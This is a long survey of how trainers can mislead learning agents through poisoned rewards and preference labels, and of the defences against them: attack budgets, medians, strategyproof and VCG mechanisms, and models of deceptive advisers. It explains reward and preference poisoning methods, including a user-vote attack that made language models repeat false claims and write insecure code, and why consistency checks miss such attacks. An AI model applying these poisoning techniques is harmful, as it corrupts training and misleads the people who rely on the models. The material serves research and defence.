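In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), the attacker can raise or lower every reward that a Q-learning agent receives, but by no more than Δ each time. The attacker wants the agent to take particular actions in a few chosen states.

If the step size shrinks over time in the standard way, the attacker can't push any Q-value permanently further than Δ/(1 − γ) from its true value. At best, the attacker can lower the Q-value of the right action by that much and raise the Q-value of the wrong one by the same amount. Let g be the difference between their true Q-values, taking the largest difference if there are several target states. Then

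the attack fails if Δ < (1 − γ) g / 2

the attack can succeed if Δ > (1 + γ) g / 2

Failure here means the attacker cannot keep the agent on the target policy in the long run. The agent might still not learn the best policy, but it is certain to learn it if Δ is also below the lower threshold, which is calculated from the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state.

Zhang and colleagues use a row of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The attacker wants an agent on the leftmost square to keep walking into the wall. Going right from there has a value of about 0.385 and going left about 0.247, so the gap is 0.139. The attack fails if the attacker's limit, Δ, is below 0.0069 and can succeed if it is above 0.132. The theory doesn't cover the values in between,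 but in the experiments an attacker with a limit of 0.1 succeeded.

The same formulas apply to the small grid world. With γ at 0.9, going right from the square beside the doorway is worth 1.88 points more than going up. To keep the agent going up, a trainer must be able to change each reward by at least 0.09 points, and being able to change it by 1.8 points is enough.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is much better than the others. This only helps if the attacker's limit stays the same. If a designer multiplied all the scores by ten and also let trainers give scores ten times larger, the attack would be no harder.

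These thresholds show how much more harm a deliberate lie can do than a random mistake of the same size. If a trainer's scores are right on average, the random errors cancel out and Q-learning still finds the best policy. An attacker's errors don't cancel out because they all push the agent in the direction the attacker wants.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) tightly characterises when reward poisoning is possible in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on known features.

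### Attackers who watch the agent learn

In the simplest attack, the attacker sets the false rewards in advance, so the same action in the same state always earns the same false reward. This works, but it can be extremely slow because the agent has to try every action in every state, largely by chance. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of states.

An *adaptive* attacker looks at the agent's current Q-values and changes each reward just enough to make the desired action look best. The attacker can also use false rewards to lead the agent to the next target state, where they want to change its behaviour. In a grid world with only a few target states, the time needed for the attack grows polynomially with the size of the grid.

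On the row of five squares, an agent under the fixed attack, which could change each reward by at most 0.2, spent about 9,430 of 100,000 steps without the Q-values the attacker wanted. Under the adaptive attack it spent about 30, but that attack could change each reward by up to 1. Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving every attack a limit of 2 on rows of 3 to 12 squares. The fixed attack's time grew roughly exponentially with the length of the row, while the adaptive attack's time grew linearly. With a limit of only 0.1 on the original row, however, watching the agent gave the attacker no advantage.

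Zhang's attacker can see the agent's Q-values and knows exactly how it learns, whereas a human trainer would usually see only the agent's behaviour. But an attacker who just wants the agent to do badly needs much less information. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested attackers who knew neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment worked. These attackers made several widely used algorithms learn poor policies by altering the reward on a small fraction of steps.

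In an adaptive attack, the score for a given move depends on what the agent has learned so far. A designer who saved the agent's Q-values along with the trainer's scores could look for this dependence. But honest people's scores also change as the agent learns, and Zhang and colleagues point out that their mathematics applies equally to a helpful teacher who chooses rewards to speed up learning. The pattern therefore shows only that a trainer is responding to the agent. To tell whether the trainer is helping, the designer needs to know which policy the scores lead to and whether that policy is good.

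### Turning comparisons into rewards

A trainer who gives preference labels can choose only which of two stretches of behaviour to prefer, not how large a false reward to give. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that false preferences are still enough to control what an agent learns.

They attack the *preference-to-reward interface*, or P2R, which Wang, Liu and Jin designed to let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn from comparisons. The algorithm asks for the reward of each stretch of behaviour it tries, and P2R estimates one as follows:

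1. At the start, the agent acts at random to produce one stretch of behaviour, the *reference*, with which P2R compares all the others.
2. If P2R already has an estimate for a stretch, it uses that.
3. If not, it looks at all the reward functions that fit the trainer's answers so far. If they roughly agree on how much better or worse the stretch is than the reference, it takes the value from any one of them.
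4. If they disagree, it asks the trainer to compare the stretch with the reference m times. It turns the share of wins into a reward and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a segment of behaviour wins 88 per cent of its comparisons with the reference, its estimated reward is 2 points higher. Repeating the comparison m times removes most of the random variation from this estimate, but it does not remove the error introduced by an attacker who can give the same false answer each time.

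### Answers from an altered reward

To steer the agent to a target policy, the attacker replaces the true reward r*(τ) of each stretch of behaviour τ with an altered one:

r†(τ) = r*(τ) if the target policy could have produced τ, and 0 otherwise

The attacker passes on the trainer's true answer when a P2R query concerns behaviour that fits the target policy. For any other query, the attacker replaces the true answer with a random one, which favours the queried stretch of behaviour over the reference τ₀ with probability σ(−r*(τ₀)). An honest trainer would favour that stretch with the same probability if its reward were zero.

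Yang, Lyu and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts an honest trainer's answers. A dishonest trainer who knew the true rewards could give the same answers directly.

In their simulation, an agent moved around a grid of 11 by 11 squares, starting in the centre. Going right was the best action everywhere, and the attacker wanted the agent to go down, which was the worst. Each comparison was between single moves, and the reference was going down from the centre. The model gives these probabilities that the trainer's answer will favour each move over the reference:

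| Move | True reward | Honest answers | Answers under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 65% | 45% |
| Up | 0.7 | 62% | 45% |
| Stay | 0.5 | 57% | 45% |
| Left | 0.3 | 52% | 45% |
| Down | 0.2 | 50% | 50% |

P2R would learn from the honest answers that going right is worth 0.6 more than going down. Under attack, it learns that every other move is worth 0.2 less than going down. In the simulation, the agent learned to go right without the attack and down with it.

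### What the theorems prove

Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove three results about whether the attack works:

- *The target policy is the best one under the altered reward.* Only behaviour that fits the target policy earns anything, and no other policy produces such behaviour more often.
- *The agent learns a policy that is nearly as good as the target policy, measured by the altered reward.* The shortfall is at most ε, the precision that the learning algorithm guarantees.
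- *The learned policy behaves much like the target policy.* The total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of behaviours, is at most ε/H, where H is the highest possible reward for a stretch.

The proof of the last result covers only cases in which the target policy's behaviour earns the maximum true reward, H. In other cases, the same argument gives a weaker bound of ε/c, where c is the lowest true reward of any stretch that the target policy can produce. If the target behaviour is worthless, c is zero and there is no bound. The altered reward is then zero everywhere, so the agent has no reason to prefer the target. The attack is therefore best suited to steering an agent towards mediocre behaviour. To make worthless behaviour attractive, an attacker would also have to lie about the target behaviour.

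The theory also assumes that the reference has a true reward of zero if the target policy could not have produced it. Suppose the reference is off target but truly worth 0.5. Under the attack's rule, the attacker would prefer an exact copy of the reference to the reference itself only 38 per cent of the time, when it should be 50. Since the reference comes from random behaviour, a real attacker can't count on it meeting the assumption. In the simulation the reference was the target action, so the problem didn't arise. An attacker could avoid the problem by drawing every answer from the altered reward, but that would falsify some answers about the target behaviour as well.

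### How much the attack costs

Yang, Lyu and colleagues measure the cost of an attack by the number of answers the attacker changes. They prove that, with high probability, it is at most of the order of

d² / (ε² α²)

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the *eluder dimension*, which measures how many comparisons the learner may need before it can predict the rest, and α is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. This limit doesn't grow with the length of training, because P2R stops asking once it can predict the answers. In the simulation, the number of stretches the attacker had to interfere with grew more slowly than the number the agent tried.

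The bound doesn't limit the share of answers the attacker changes, because it comes from counting every question P2R asks and would hold even if the attacker changed every answer. In the table, the attacker redraws the answers about four of the five moves, and about half of the redrawn answers about going right differ from the originals. An attacker could get the same 45 per cent with fewer changes by flipping only about three in ten of the answers that favoured going right.

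### An honest trainer with another goal

The answers under attack fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the altered reward in place of the true one, so a test of internal consistency would not detect the attack. Repeated questions give stable proportions of answers, and the estimated rewards form a coherent ranking. An honest trainer who wanted the agent to go down would answer the same way. Even a learner that estimated the trainer's reliability from these answers, as TriTrust-PBRL does, would therefore have no basis for rating a lone trainer unreliable.

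Under the altered reward, everything outside the target policy is equally worthless. A designer who noticed this odd pattern might become suspicious. But a safety inspector who fails any departure from an approved route would have the same preferences, and an attacker could choose a less conspicuous reward.

An anchor would expose this attack quickly. The attack is almost the reverse of targeted corruption, because the attacker tells the truth about the target and lies about everything else, so most check questions would draw a lie. If the designer knew that going right was 0.6 better than the reference, an honest trainer should favour going right 65 per cent of the time. After about two dozen answers, a rate of 45 per cent would be two standard errors below that. An accuracy estimate based on known answers would catch this attacker, but it would also reject an honest trainer who had misunderstood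 the goal.

### Defending within an attack budget

Yang, Lyu and colleagues also propose a defence, which doesn't try to identify the attacker. It assumes an attack budget of at most K false answers about each stretch of behaviour, out of the m that P2R requests. If o is the share of answers that favour the stretch, the learner replaces it with

o′ = o + γ(1 − o), where γ = K / (K + m)

This γ is not the discount factor. With K = 10 and m = 90, a share of 45 per cent becomes 50.5 per cent, and 65 per cent becomes 68.5 per cent. The method raises low shares the most because an attacker may have pushed them down. This gives the agent more reason to explore behaviour that the trainer seems to dislike.

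This adjustment can't repair a false ranking, because it never changes the order of two shares. Exploring a stretch again doesn't produce new answers about it either, since P2R reuses its old estimate. In the proof, the adjustment only adds to the error that the learner has to tolerate. The protection comes from asking so many times that K false answers hardly affect the average. The guarantee requires

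m ≥ 32 K √d / (α ε₀)

where ε₀ is the precision that the learner needs in its reward estimates. If an attacker can change all the answers about a stretch, no algorithm can defend against them.

In the simulation, the defended agent took the best action 97.72 per cent of the time, the same as an undefended agent that nobody attacked. This was a very easy test, because the attacker could change only about one answer in 1.6 million. With the settings given for the attack simulation, the defence's formulas give about 8 trillion answers per stretch, of which the attacker could falsify about 5 million. So few false answers should barely affect even an undefended agent, but the experiment did not test one against this limited attacker. No human trainer could answer trillions of questions, and with a realistic number the guarantee would no longer apply.

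### Guessing the budget

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) gives a stronger result for a simpler problem. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a new situation, picks two actions, and receives one answer about which is better. Its choices don't affect which situation comes next. The adversary sees the two actions and the true answer before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most K answers in total.

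Their algorithm also leaves the adversary unidentified. It gives each answer the weight

w = min(1, a / u)

where u is the learner's uncertainty about that comparison, and a is a setting that gets smaller as the assumed budget grows. A false answer does the most damage where the learner has seen few similar comparisons, because little else contradicts it. The algorithm gives those answers less weight, including the honest ones.

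Regret here is the total reward that both chosen actions lose compared with the best one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is at most

d√T / κ + dK / κ

In this formula, d is the number of features that describe an action, and κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. The first term is the regret from learning from a trainer who makes only the mistakes that the preference model predicts. The second term grows in proportion to the number of flips. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

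The designer has to choose K, a guess at the number of flips, in advance. If K is too high, the guarantee still holds, but it depends on K instead of the true number of flips. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and regret may grow in proportion to T, which means the learner may never stop making mistakes that lose reward.

With 10,000 rounds, √T is 100. A guess of 100 flips makes the two terms equal, which only doubles the bound. A guess of 1,000 makes the second term ten times the first, even if nobody lies. With a guess of 100, a 101st flip voids the guarantee, although the learner's actual performance may decline more gradually.

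A better algorithm can't remove this trade-off. Di and colleagues cite a proof that a method that is nearly optimal without an attack can't also keep its regret growing more slowly than T against an adversary with a budget of order √T or more. Some methods adapt to an unknown budget, but they only work against adversaries who must decide whether to lie before seeing the learner's choice, and a human trainer has to see two actions to compare them.

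An attacker also benefits from choosing when to lie. It can wait for comparisons where the slope is small, which an honest trainer would nearly always answer the same way. For the Bradley–Terry model, κ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows, which makes the bound very loose. Di and colleagues designed a second algorithm that removes κ from the √T term, but κ remains in the term for false answers.

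Honest mistakes also count against the budget, just as lies do. A trainer who makes random mistakes in 10 per cent of their answers, beyond those the preference model predicts, would give about 1,000 false answers over 10,000 rounds. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to set K as high for this trainer as for one who told 1,000 well-chosen lies, even though the random mistakes would probably do much less harm.

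The bound also doesn't carry over directly to the grid world. A bad choice in Di's problem hurts the learner only in that round, but one piece of false advice beside the doorway can send the agent back and add several steps to its route.

### Fixed data sets and users' votes

Budgets are also common in research on models that learn from a fixed set of preference labels. Here the attacker can't react as the model learns, but can study the whole data set before choosing which labels to flip. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a lower limit on the number of flips needed to reach a target policy exactly:

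flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

‖g†‖ measures how strongly the honest labels would pull a model away from the target policy, and β is a training setting. If ‖g†‖ is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. The pull is a sum over all the labels, so a larger honest data set will usually raise this minimum. The minimum applies to simplified policies, and making that many flips doesn't guarantee success. Determining whether any set of flips would work is computationally hard in general.

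*Robust Direct Preference Optimization* describes a defence that drops the K labels whose flipping would do the most damage, and a gentler version that gradually reduces their weight. Yang and colleagues divide the remaining error into the honest information the defence loses and the effect of any flips that survive it. When labels are dropped, the error from lost information is at most 4βK/N, where N is the number of labels, so a designer who overestimates K loses more honest information even if nobody attacks. In their experiments, dropping labels helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the influential ones.

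An attacker may not need access to the labels, because companies also train language models on ordinary users' votes on their answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. After training on a few hundred of this user's votes mixed with ordinary feedback, the model repeated false claims in contexts quite different from those in which the user had voted. The attack made it describe an invented animal as real, spread false financial news and write insecure code.

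The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a routine test of its quality would not have revealed the problem. However, the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and in the experiment on invented facts the user's votes made up a tenth of the training examples. One person's share of the feedback on a large service would normally be far smaller. Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, which would mean that a service's size protects it less than it seems to.

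Each of these votes was a valid use of the voting button, and someone who believed the false news might have voted the same way.

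## Trainers who misreport to get their own way

Strategic trainers want to influence the agent, not damage it, so a designer may be able to make honesty their best option instead of trying to catch them lying.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose three trainers each report the position they want on some scale, such as how cautious the agent should be, and the learner uses the average. Their honest positions are 0, 0 and 1, which average to 1/3. The third trainer can raise the average to 1 by reporting 3. If one of the others responds with −3, the average drops to 0, so the result depends on who exaggerates most.

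If the learner uses the median, or middle report, the result is 0 whether the third trainer reports 3 or 300. Lying also doesn't help when all the positions differ. With honest positions of 0, 0.4 and 1, the median is 0.4. The trainer at 1 can change it only by reporting less than 0.4, which moves the median further from 1, and the trainer at 0.4 already has what they want. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how far away the outer trainers are.

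A trainer who gives preference labels instead of numerical scores can still exaggerate by choosing their favoured option more consistently than their true preference warrants. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values one option 0.2 points above another picks it 55 per cent of the time. If they pick it every time, the learner infers a much stronger preference.

### When a method is strategyproof

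Kleine Buening and colleagues study k trainers who each label n pairs. Trainer i's true reward is

rᵢ(s, a) = θᵢ · φ(s, a)

where φ lists known features of an action and θᵢ gives the value that the trainer puts on each feature. The learner wants the policy with the highest average reward across the trainers, but a trainer may answer as if their values were θ̃ᵢ instead. A method is *strategyproof* if, whatever the others report,

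E[Jᵢ(π)] ≥ E[Jᵢ(π̃)] for every θ̃ᵢ

Here π is the policy the method learns when trainer i answers according to θᵢ, π̃ is the policy it learns when the trainer answers according to θ̃ᵢ, and Jᵢ is the trainer's true expected reward.

The definition compares whole ways of answering because an honest trainer sometimes picks the worse option by chance. If the trainer noticed the slip and changed the label, it would be hard to tell that correction from manipulation using a definition based on single labels. But comparing whole ways of answering leaves out a trainer who lies only about chosen pairs, unless a single set of feature values would produce all of that trainer's answers.

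### What one strategic trainer can cost the others

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two trainers and two actions:

| Action | Worth to trainer 1 | Worth to trainer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

A learner that maximises the total picks a. But trainer 1 can make a appear worthless to them by pretending to dislike a feature that only a has. The apparent total for a then falls to 1/2, so the learner picks b. Trainer 1 gains 1/4 and trainer 2 loses 1/2. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off trainer.

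The loss can be much larger. Suppose action a is worth about 0.25 to each of four honest trainers and nothing to a fifth. Action b is worth 0.1 to the fifth trainer and nothing to the others, but it also has a feature that nobody cares about. The fifth trainer claims to care only about that feature, as strongly as the method allows. Action b then appears to be worth 0.995, just above a's total of 0.99. The learner picks b, and the true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

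Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic trainer can destroy nearly all the achievable reward in this way. Their example requires the honest trainers' preferences to be weak compared with the strongest the method accepts. A lower maximum on the strength of reported preferences would have prevented the lie in that example.

### What a strategyproof method must give up

With k trainers and no further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total. For ten trainers, that limit is a tenth, and more labels don't raise it.

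The proof treats the problem as an election in which the actions are candidates and the trainers are voters. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates and that no voter can manipulate must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects the same voter's favourite. Suppose that favourite is worth 1 to the dictator and almost nothing to anyone else, while another action is worth nearly 1 to each of the k trainers. The dictatorship then achieves a total of about 1 when nearly k was available.

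Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't solve the problem. If the trainers all have different favourites but share a second choice they like almost as much, the lottery never picks that compromise.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the agent can set each feature independently of the others. In the small grid world, this fails for the features "reaches the goal" and "stays away from the wall", because the only route to the goal is through the doorway. Where the assumption holds, the best policy pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction the trainers want. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), works as follows:

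1. It estimates each trainer's values from that trainer's labels alone.
2. It draws a region around each estimate that is likely to contain the values the trainer reported.
3. It considers every way of picking one point from each region, and takes the median for each feature.
4. It chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the learner knew everyone's reported values exactly, each trainer would do best to report honestly. Only the sign of the median would matter for each feature, so exaggerating would achieve nothing, and reporting the wrong sign could only move the median away from what the trainer wants.

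With a limited number of labels, estimation errors can change a sign, which leaves some room to gain by lying. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain is at most

constant × κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features. The coverage figure κᵢ is large if the trainer's comparisons reveal little about some policy the agent might adopt. It has to take account of every possible policy, because a lie could lead the agent to any of them. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels. Trainers who use the remaining room to exaggerate do no harm, because they push their estimates further from zero in the direction they really want, which makes an accidental change of sign less likely.

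The learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the sum of two terms, ignoring constants and logarithms:

√(d/k) + k κ* √(d/n)

Here κ* measures how well the trainers' comparisons cover the best policy. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more trainers join. The second comes from errors in estimating the trainers' values. If the number of trainers doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep the second term constant.

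The first term relies on the median approaching the average as the number of trainers grows, which may not happen if preferences are lopsided. Suppose two-thirds of trainers mildly dislike a feature, at −0.1, and the rest strongly like it, at +1. The average is about +0.27, but the median stays near −0.1 in any large group. The algorithm would therefore discourage the feature even though the average preference favors it, and adding trainers would not correct this.

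### Counting sides instead of strengths

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study other strategyproof methods for trainers whose preferences depend linearly on known features. In *voting by issues*, the system uses only which side each person takes on each question, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. In a *random dictatorship*, the system acts on the preferences of a randomly chosen participant. A single model can at least approximately reproduce this method's average effect on everyone's welfare, so the system doesn't need to store a separate model for each person.

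Random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare when a large majority has a weak preference and a few people strongly want the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, and found that it lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare in each case. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to how much welfare is typically lost by making honesty the best strategy.

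They also prove that ordinary training on pooled labels approaches voting by issues if every trainer always picks the option they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face in use. Trainers then cannot exaggerate, because they already answer with complete consistency. So ordinary training rewards exaggeration to the extent that honest trainers answer inconsistently.

### Charging for influence

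Another approach is to charge each trainer for the loss their influence causes the others, which economists call a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment. In the example with actions a and b, an honest trainer 1 pays nothing, because trainer 2 wants a too. If trainer 1 lies to get b, trainer 2 loses 1/2, so trainer 1 pays 1/2. That leaves trainer 1 with 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4, compared with 1/2 for telling the truth.

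Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to groups that share one language model, such as hospitals with different specialities. They prove that, without payments, a group can nearly always do better by understating how much it likes its least favourite answer. With VCG-type payments, reporting honestly is always a group's best option.

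They tested this with two simulated groups and versions of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without payments, a group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or its differences from the other group. With payments, honesty gave the best result in every case they tested.

The exact payments take a lot of computation, because for each group the provider has to train an extra model without that group to find out how much its influence hurt the others. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping those extra runs early. This keeps the incentive to be honest, but the provider may sometimes have to pay a group instead of charging it.

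*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) shows that a planner can calculate such payments from pairwise preferences. In its simulated electricity market, households compare options for changing when they heat or cool their homes. After 1,000 comparisons each, a household that exaggerated its costs could gain up to 0.22 if the planner paid the household's apparent costs, but at most 0.03 with VCG payments. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that the planner might not be able to cover the payments. Volunteers who train an agent may also be unwilling to pay, or have no reason to care about the money.

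### When someone can check the answer later

Some trainers care more about their influence or pay than about what the agent does. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers phone users who report probabilities, such as the chance that a road is congested. Road sensors later provide the right answer, which serves as a reference.

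Even with this anchor, a badly designed reward for accuracy encourages lying. Suppose the outcome is 1 if the road is congested and 0 if it is clear. A report within 0.2 of the outcome gets a weight of 1, one within 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5, and any other report gets 0. A user who believes congestion is 60 per cent likely can expect a weight of 0.3 if they report 60 per cent, but 0.6 if they report 80 per cent.

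Hao and Duan instead update each user's weight w after every round with

w ← w (1 − α × average squared error)

If a user believes the probability is p and reports q, their expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

A user's expected loss is smallest when the report q equals the user's belief p, so honest reports keep the most weight. Over T rounds with N users, the total loss from combining the reports exceeds the best single user's total loss by at most 3√(T ln N / 2), so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

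This works for trainers who want weight, but not necessarily for those who want a particular outcome. Someone who lives on a quiet street might report congestion there to keep other drivers away. With 5 users, 500 rounds and 20 questions per round, Hao and Duan's formula sets α to about 0.053. A completely false answer to one question then reduces a previously accurate user's weight by only about 0.27 per cent, a loss the resident might gladly accept.

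### Is a trainer who disagrees unreliable?

Accuracy estimates don't reliably detect strategic trainers, because the estimates measure agreement with a standard, which may be the majority's opinion. Suppose most trainers prefer one option in every pair by 2 points, while one trainer prefers the other by 0.2. If this trainer is honest, they agree with the majority 45 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic as before, TriTrust-PBRL, the method with signed trust values, would give them a trust of about −0.1, nearly the same as it would give someone who guesses. If they exaggerate by always choosing their preferred option, their trust becomes strongly negative, and the learner counts their labels as support for the majority. A trainer who exaggerates on the majority's side gains trust.

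Weighting trainers by accuracy can give them a reason to lie. Hao and Duan prove that methods like Dawid–Skene reward workers for siding with the majority. A trainer with unusual views could side with the majority on questions they don't care about, then use the trust they earn to influence the results on questions they do care about. Disguised attackers in crowd labelling use the same strategy.

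Reducing a dissenter's weight makes sense when the question has a factual answer, as with congestion, but on questions of preference it gives people less say for having different values. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some annotators have no real preference about what they are judging, so their answers may not reflect their values.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) instead proposes judging users by an external standard. Users see answers from two language models, one known to be better, and a preference for the better model is treated as a sign of careful work. This could filter out careless users, but a strategic user could pass by answering honestly whenever they had nothing at stake, and an honest user with unusual tastes might fail.

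*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits how much a group can gain by manipulation, according to the group's true share of the population, instead of rating individuals. This limits what a small group can gain by lying, and the designer doesn't have to decide whether its members are sincere.

### Trainers who want to do damage

Incentives remove the benefit of lying without requiring the designer to judge anyone's motives, but only if the designer knows what trainers want. A saboteur may not respond to these incentives. In the example with two actions, someone who wanted to hurt trainer 2 might think action b was worth paying 1/2 for. Even if a saboteur reported honestly what they wanted, the report would pull the agent towards harm, and strategyproofness doesn't prevent that.

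The median does limit the damage, much as an attack budget does. If most trainers are honest, the median always lies within the range of the honest trainers' reports, however extreme the saboteurs' reports are. But that range may include both good and bad outcomes. If two honest trainers want a feature and two others don't, a fifth trainer who wants to do harm can decide whether the agent pursues it.

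## Theories of advisers who may intend to deceive

When the designer doesn't know what trainers want, an agent could try to infer their motives from what they say. Psychologists and economists have built models of this problem that treat an adviser's competence and intentions separately. The advisers in these models tell children what objects are called or tell investors what to buy, but the reasoning also applies to trainers.

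### Knowledge and helpfulness as separate traits

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, model a child who hears an informant name an object. The informant is either knowledgeable (k = 1) or not (k = 0), and means either to help (h = 1) or to mislead (h = −1). When the informant gives the label ℓ, the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer k, h and the true label s together:

P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h)

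The last three terms are the learner's prior beliefs. The term before them is the probability that such an informant would give this label. Informants first form a belief b about the right label and then decide what to say, so

P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ P(ℓ | b, h) P(b | k, s)

where the sum is over all possible beliefs. A knowledgeable informant always believes the true label, and an ignorant one believes a label picked at random. What they say then depends on their intent:

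P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P(b | ℓ, h)ʰ

A helpful informant favours labels that would lead the learner to share the informant's belief. For a misleading informant the exponent is −1, so the informant is least likely to choose the label that would best reveal its belief.

In a simplified case, there are four possible labels and the learner already knows the right one. Helpful informants always say what they believe, misleading ones never do, and no informant changes type. The learner starts out 60 per cent confident that the informant is knowledgeable and 60 per cent confident that the informant is helpful.

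| Informant | Chance of a correct label | Prior belief | After one wrong label | After three wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable, helpful | 100% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Knowledgeable, misleading | 0% | 24% | 44% | 59% |
| Ignorant, helpful | 25% | 24% | 33% | 25% |
| Ignorant, misleading | 25% | 16% | 22% | 17% |

In this model, each wrong label raises the probability that the informant is a knowledgeable deceiver, because someone who was guessing would sometimes be right. Being wrong more often than chance requires knowing the answer. The labels never change the relative probability of the two ignorant informants, because ignorant informants are equally accurate whether they mean to help or deceive.

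The model has no type for an honest person with a consistent misunderstanding, so it would classify a trainer who had mixed up the buttons as a knowledgeable deceiver.

### What children make of a liar

Shafto and colleagues compared their model with four earlier studies of preschool children. In one, children watched two people name familiar objects and then chose whom to ask about a new one. Four-year-olds clearly preferred someone who had always been right to someone who had always been wrong, but had little or no preference between people who had been right 75 and 25 per cent of the time. In another study, children preferred their own teacher to a stranger until the teacher misnamed familiar objects and the stranger named them correctly.

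In the third study, most of a group gave an object one name and a single dissenter gave it another. Children believed the majority. In the model, this is because people who are guessing are unlikely to agree. With four labels, three guessers have only a 1 in 16 chance of all picking the same one. Shafto and colleagues note that this argument fails if the group has colluded.

In the fourth study, a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and pointed to one. At first, four-year-olds always chose the cup the puppet pointed to. After an experimenter warned them that the puppet "always tells lies", they chose the other cup about 77 per cent of the time.

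A model of knowledge alone can't explain that switch, because the worst informant in such a model is one who guesses. A single accuracy figure below one half could explain the switch, but not why it matters whether the puppet looked under the cups. Suppose a child is 90 per cent sure that the puppet knows where the sweet is and 90 per cent sure that it wants to mislead. In the simplified model, the cup it points to has a 14 per cent chance of holding the sweet. If the child knew that the puppet had not looked, the chance would be 50 per cent. A learner that had recorded only the 14 per cent accuracy would choose the other cup in both cases.

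The model's predictions correlated with the four-year-olds' choices at 0.82. Shafto and colleagues fitted the two priors, both 0.6, to two of the studies. For the others, they set some priors by hand to reflect what the children already knew or had heard. The puppet study therefore shows that children can use a warning about intent, but not that they can detect bad intent for themselves.

Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet after the warning. The model fit them best with a stronger prior that people are helpful, 0.9 instead of 0.6, although Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have understood the word "liar". Later work by Eaves and Shafto, covering a much wider age range, also found that children's reasoning about intent develops while their reasoning about knowledge hardly changes.

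Other models, such as the one in *Do I know that you know what you know?* (Buchsbaum, Bridgers and colleagues, 2012), also consider how sure an informant sounds and how well that confidence matches what the informant knows. This could help a learner recognise an honest trainer who is guessing, but a liar can sound confident too.

In Shafto and colleagues' account, the only deceiver lies every time. They point out that real deceivers sometimes tell the truth in order to mislead, but they leave that case, which economists had already studied, to future work.

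### Friends, enemies and stakes

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with unknown motives. The adviser may be a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the listener to make bad decisions. An adviser gains trust by giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy may also tell the truth for a while and then use that trust to deceive the listener.

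*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) gives an example from the Second World War. German counter-intelligence took over radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and used them to send Moscow accurate and important information, presumably to keep Moscow's trust until a false message could do serious harm.

The payoffs that Ettinger and Jehiel use make it possible to work out a small version with two rounds. In each round the right answer, s, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The adviser knows it and sends a report. The agent then picks a number a between 0 and 1, and afterwards learns the right answer. The agent loses

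w (a − s)²

where w is the stake, and an enemy gains the same amount. The agent does best if the distance d between its number and the report equals the probability that the report is false. An enemy therefore gains w(1 − d)² from a lie and wd² from the truth.

Suppose the adviser is a friend with probability 0.8, and the stake is 1 in the first round and 5 in the second. The agent expects an enemy to tell the truth first and lie second, so it follows the first report exactly and stays 0.2 away from the second. An enemy can then choose between two plans:

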